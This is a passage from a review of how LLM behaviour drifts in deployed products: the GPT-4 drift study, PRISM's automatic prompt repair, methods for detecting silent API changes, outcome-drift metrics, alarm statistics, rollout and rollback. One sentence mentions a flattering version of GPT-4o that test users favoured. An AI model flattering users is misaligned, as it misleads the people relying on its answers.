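The first version of the study covered four kinds of task, but its only mathematics test was the one in the first row. Many readers took the collapse on that test as proof that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) criticised the study for confusing a change in behaviour with a loss of capability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They thought neither version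 was really checking whether the numbers were prime.

The later test partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. If half of its numbers were prime and the earlier results for primes still held, the June version got nearly every composite right, as a model that always answers "composite" would. On the same assumptions, the March version got about 70% of the composites right, so it was not just guessing "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognise, and this may explain why the March version did so much worse in their test.

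The objection is stronger for code. The June version wrote more correct programs than its predecessor but wrapped them in formatting marks that made them fail when run directly. A product that passed the reply straight to another program would have stopped working, even though its prompt had not changed and the model had improved. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that behaviour drift can hurt users about as much as lost capability, because a product depends on the prompts its developers found to work.

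Chen and colleagues also found that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on a puzzle about counting certain whole numbers by 56.6 percentage points in March but only 3.2 in June. In contrast, a ready-made question-answering program with a fixed prompt improved. It gave the expected answer 1.2% of the time with the March version and 37.8% with the June version, partly because the March version had often ignored the required format.

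OpenAI offered both versions under dated names, so the study compared two known releases and did not uncover a hidden change. James Zou, a co-author, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

### PRISM's daily tests and repairs

Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026), in *PRISM*, describe a system that reruns a deployed prompt's full test suite every day and proposes a repaired prompt when a test that used to pass fails. They built it for customer-service agents on Yellow.ai, a platform for business chatbots. It has five stages:

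1. A language model reads the requirements in plain language and writes the test cases. Each case has the customer's side of a conversation, the criteria for passing, and made-up replies from tools such as a billing system.
2. The system plays out each conversation with the prompt under test and supplies the made-up tool replies.
3. A model judge compares the transcript with the criteria. A case passes only if it meets all of them.
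4. When a case fails, a model identifies the section of the prompt responsible and rewrites it. The system then repeats the tests, normally for up to ten rounds.
5. After release, the system runs the suite daily. A new failure sends the prompt back to stage 4, and a person reviews the repaired version before it goes live.

Chaitanya and Gundakaram monitored 35 agents daily for 21 days, for a total of 735 runs. Every test passed in 728 of them (99.0%). The other seven runs, spread over four agents, had failures that the system repaired within 24 hours. The 99% figure, which they call "production reliability", is the share of simulated test runs without a failure and doesn't measure how many customers got the right help.

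The seven failures may not have been drift. The suites averaged 52 cases, so the system simulated about 38,000 conversations in three weeks. If each failed run contained one failed case, about one conversation in 5,500 failed, and occasional mistakes by the agent or the judge could easily explain that. The paper's definition of drift even includes random variation in the model's answers, and the paper does not report rerunning the failed cases with the unchanged prompt. Rerunning each case five or ten times would take little compute and would show whether the failure persists.

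Both authors work for Yellow.ai, whose platform ran all the agents, so they have an interest in a good result. The system used GPT-4.1 by default to write the tests, play the agent, judge the transcripts and repair the prompt. An error in how GPT-4.1 interprets a requirement can therefore recur at every stage. As the main safeguard, staff reviewed and edited the tests before use.

Automatic repairs can also cause prompt drift. An early version of PRISM rewrote the entire prompt after each failure, which often fixed the failing case but broke others that had passed. Restricting it to the section at fault worked better, but an average round of repair still changed 20 to 50 lines. If the four affected agents kept failing at the same rate, each would need about 30 repairs a year. Each repair is based on how the model behaved on one day, and it stays in the prompt even if the provider later reverses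 its change. If the failure was random, the repair adds instructions to correct a fault that never existed.

A team that uses a prompt-repair system should treat its proposals like any other prompt edit, with a version number, a recorded reason and a paired test. That test needs cases the system has not seen, because the system keeps rewriting the prompt until it passes the system's own tests. The reviewer can also schedule a later test without the repair to see whether the repair is still needed.

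### The same prompts across Claude versions

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran each three to five times. Functions for logging in and querying databases remained stable. Tasks that required JSON varied most. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data, and some models added explanations to replies that should have contained only code. An average over all the tasks would have partly hidden these problems.

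The study is small, and the researchers call it exploratory. They ran the prompts by hand on Claude's website and report examples instead of failure rates. The website adds its own system prompt, which Anthropic revises between models, so that prompt may cause some of the differences. In one case, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change at Anthropic, but with so few runs, ordinary randomness could explain it.

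One proposal is for the company running a product to write down what it needs from the model, group its tests by risk, and block a model update if any group falls below its threshold. In the proposal's example, 95% of the programs must pass their tests, all JSON must be valid, and there must be no security violations. This check works when the company decides when to switch models. A silent change to the model bypasses it, so the company also has to run the same tests on a schedule.

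### Detecting a change from one token

Running a full suite every hour would be expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper signs that a hosted model has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the log probabilities that some services return with a reply. These show how likely the model considered each of the top candidates for the next token. The method compares two periods:

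1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token, along with the log probabilities of the top candidates. Repeat this many times in each period, because the numbers vary slightly between identical requests.
2. For each candidate token, calculate its average log probability in each period.
3. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignore its sign, and average the differences over all n tokens:

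   S = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₙ|) / n

4. Mix the samples from both periods, split them at random into two groups of the original size, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.
5. The share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one is the p-value. If it is very small, the model has probably changed.

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.2, −2.0 and −4.0 in the first week and −0.3, −1.7 and −4.2 in the second. The differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so S is 0.2. If only four of 1,000 random splits produce an S of 0.2 or more, p is 0.004.

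Training usually adjusts all of a model's parameters slightly, so even a nonsense prompt like "x" can reveal that a model has been trained further for an unrelated purpose. In tests on small open-weight models, this method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 hosted models hourly for over four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. They found none in OpenAI's 19 models. No provider confirmed a change. Two replied that they could not share details, and two did not answer.

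The method has practical limits. Only 23% of the model services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through that gateway, which makes each check more expensive. A provider could also shorten its model's replies at busy times without affecting the first token.

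A newer method needs only the model's ordinary replies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the model alternates between them even at temperature zero. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of the two answers. A single prompt is weak evidence, because three samples from an unchanged model with an even tie would agree by chance 25% of the time. The researchers therefore used five prompts. The samples would agree on all five by chance only about once in 1,000 checks (0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001).

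Monitoring 53 hosted models for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. An earlier method, *You've Changed* (2025), needs much more text. It generated 2,000 fictional reviews with each model and compared their linguistic features.

None of these methods measures whether customers are worse off. A detector that can detect one step of training will also flag changes that no customer would notice. A team can best use such a detector to decide when to run its full regression suite.

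### The share of requests whose outcome changes

Once a team knows that something has changed, it needs to find the requests affected. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest sorting each result into a type, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the customer to a person or authorising an action. The behaviour drift between version t of a system and the next version is then

D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x))

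where g(x) is the type of outcome for request x. In practice, D is the share of saved requests whose type differs between the versions.

Suppose a shop runs 500 saved requests through the old and new versions of its assistant. The new version passes 12 requests to staff that the old one answered, and answers 8 that the old one passed to staff. The total passed to staff rises by only 4, which would be easy to miss on a daily chart, but 20 outcomes have changed, so D is 4%.

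D cannot show whether those 20 changes are improvements, so somebody has to read them. It also misses any change in content that leaves the type of reply the same. If the assistant used to quote a 14-day return period and now quotes 30 days, both replies count as answers and D is zero. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the answers for correctness as well. D also includes the noise floor, and it gives a harmless extra handover the same weight as an unauthorised refund.

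Saved requests slowly become less typical of what customers ask. Abbas and colleagues advise testing each update on both a fixed regression set and a fresh set of requests that reflects how use has shifted.

### Live measures and false alarms

Live traffic contains new questions that a saved test set lacks, but it rarely comes with correct answers. Teams mostly track what software can recognise: replies in the wrong format, refusals, handovers to staff, failed tool calls, reply length and cost.

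Small changes in these measures take many requests to confirm. Suppose 2% of an assistant's replies have a format error, and the team wants to notice if a new version raises this to 4%. Customers send different requests to each version, so the paired formula does not apply. At 5% significance and 80% power, each version needs

n ≈ (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140 requests

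A busy shop collects enough requests in an hour, while an internal tool with 50 requests a day would need more than six weeks to test both versions. Rarer faults take far longer to confirm. Detecting a rise in the fault rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 requests per version.

Watching more measures produces more false alarms. If a team checks 20 independent measures every day at the 5% level, and nothing has changed, it will get

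20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm a day on average

If a team tests 20 independent measures each day at a 5% significance threshold, at least one will give a false alarm on 64% of days (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), and staff will soon stop investigating. A stricter threshold of 0.25% for each measure reduces false alarms to about one every 20 days, but real problems then take longer to detect.

Repeating a test over time causes the same problem even with a single measure. Farran (2026) notes in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a test designed for one fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if a team keeps applying it to new data. In Li's experiment on judges' scores, a common test that compares recent scores with earlier ones raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

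A test that Li designed for continuous checking had a false alarm rate of only 3%. Such tests work like a series of bets that are fair as long as nothing has changed. A gambler who starts with £1, makes only fair bets and cannot borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. A team can therefore check after every request and raise the alarm when the imaginary balance reaches £20, and the risk of a false alarm will be no more than 5% however long the test runs.

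Li's test graded the same saved replies repeatedly, whereas live traffic keeps changing. A shop gets more complaints after Christmas and different questions at weekends. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the user's prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools and the policy on refusals among the things that can drift. A statistically correct alarm can therefore reflect only a routine change in traffic, such as the start of the working week.

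### Gradual rollout, logs and rollback

Comparing two versions over the same hours avoids the Monday problem. In a gradual rollout, a team gives a new prompt to perhaps 5% of customers, compares their results with everyone else's, and raises the share as long as the results don't get worse. A change in the provider's model or in the weather affects both groups, so a difference between them is probably due to the prompt. A shop with 10,000 requests a day would collect 1,140 for the new prompt in a little over two days. The software should assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version, because a customer who meets both may get contradictory answers.

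A rollout can reveal only the problems that its measures detect, as OpenAI found when test users' votes favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o. It also does not protect against a provider's change that reaches all customers at once, so the team needs its scheduled tests to detect such changes.

To trace a bad reply, the team has to log its prompt version, the exact model name, the time, the settings, and the versions of any tool descriptions and retrieved documents. The time matters because the model may change while its name stays the same. Facchini wants providers to identify the model version in every response. But Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers disclosed in its responses how it had routed a request, so even a careful log may be incomplete.

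Rollback means restoring the last version that worked. With good records, a team can do this for a prompt in minutes, if it also restores any tool descriptions and settings that changed at the same time. The team cannot restore a model that the provider has altered or retired, and the old prompt may not suit the new model. Chishti and colleagues include a fallback among their remedies. A fallback model from another provider needs its own prompt, tested in advance.

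### Why complaints still matter

Automatic measures cover only the faults that someone chose to count. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Users noticed the problems with Claude Code, Grok and GPT-4o before the companies explained them.

Complaints are especially useful for finding rare faults. Suppose one reply in 2,000 gives dangerous advice about a product, and the shop's assistant handles 10,000 requests a day. An employee who reads 100 random conversations a day will find such a reply about once every 20 days. But five customers a day receive one, and if one in ten of them complains, the shop will get a complaint about every two days.

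Staff investigating a complaint need to find the conversation in the logs, identify the prompt and model that produced it, and run the same request several times. If the fault recurs, the request belongs in the regression suite. The number of complaints is a poor measure of quality, because it rises with press coverage and many unhappy customers never write in. Customers also seldom report mistakes they can't recognise or that benefit them, such as a refund the policy does not allow, so someone still has to read the random sample.
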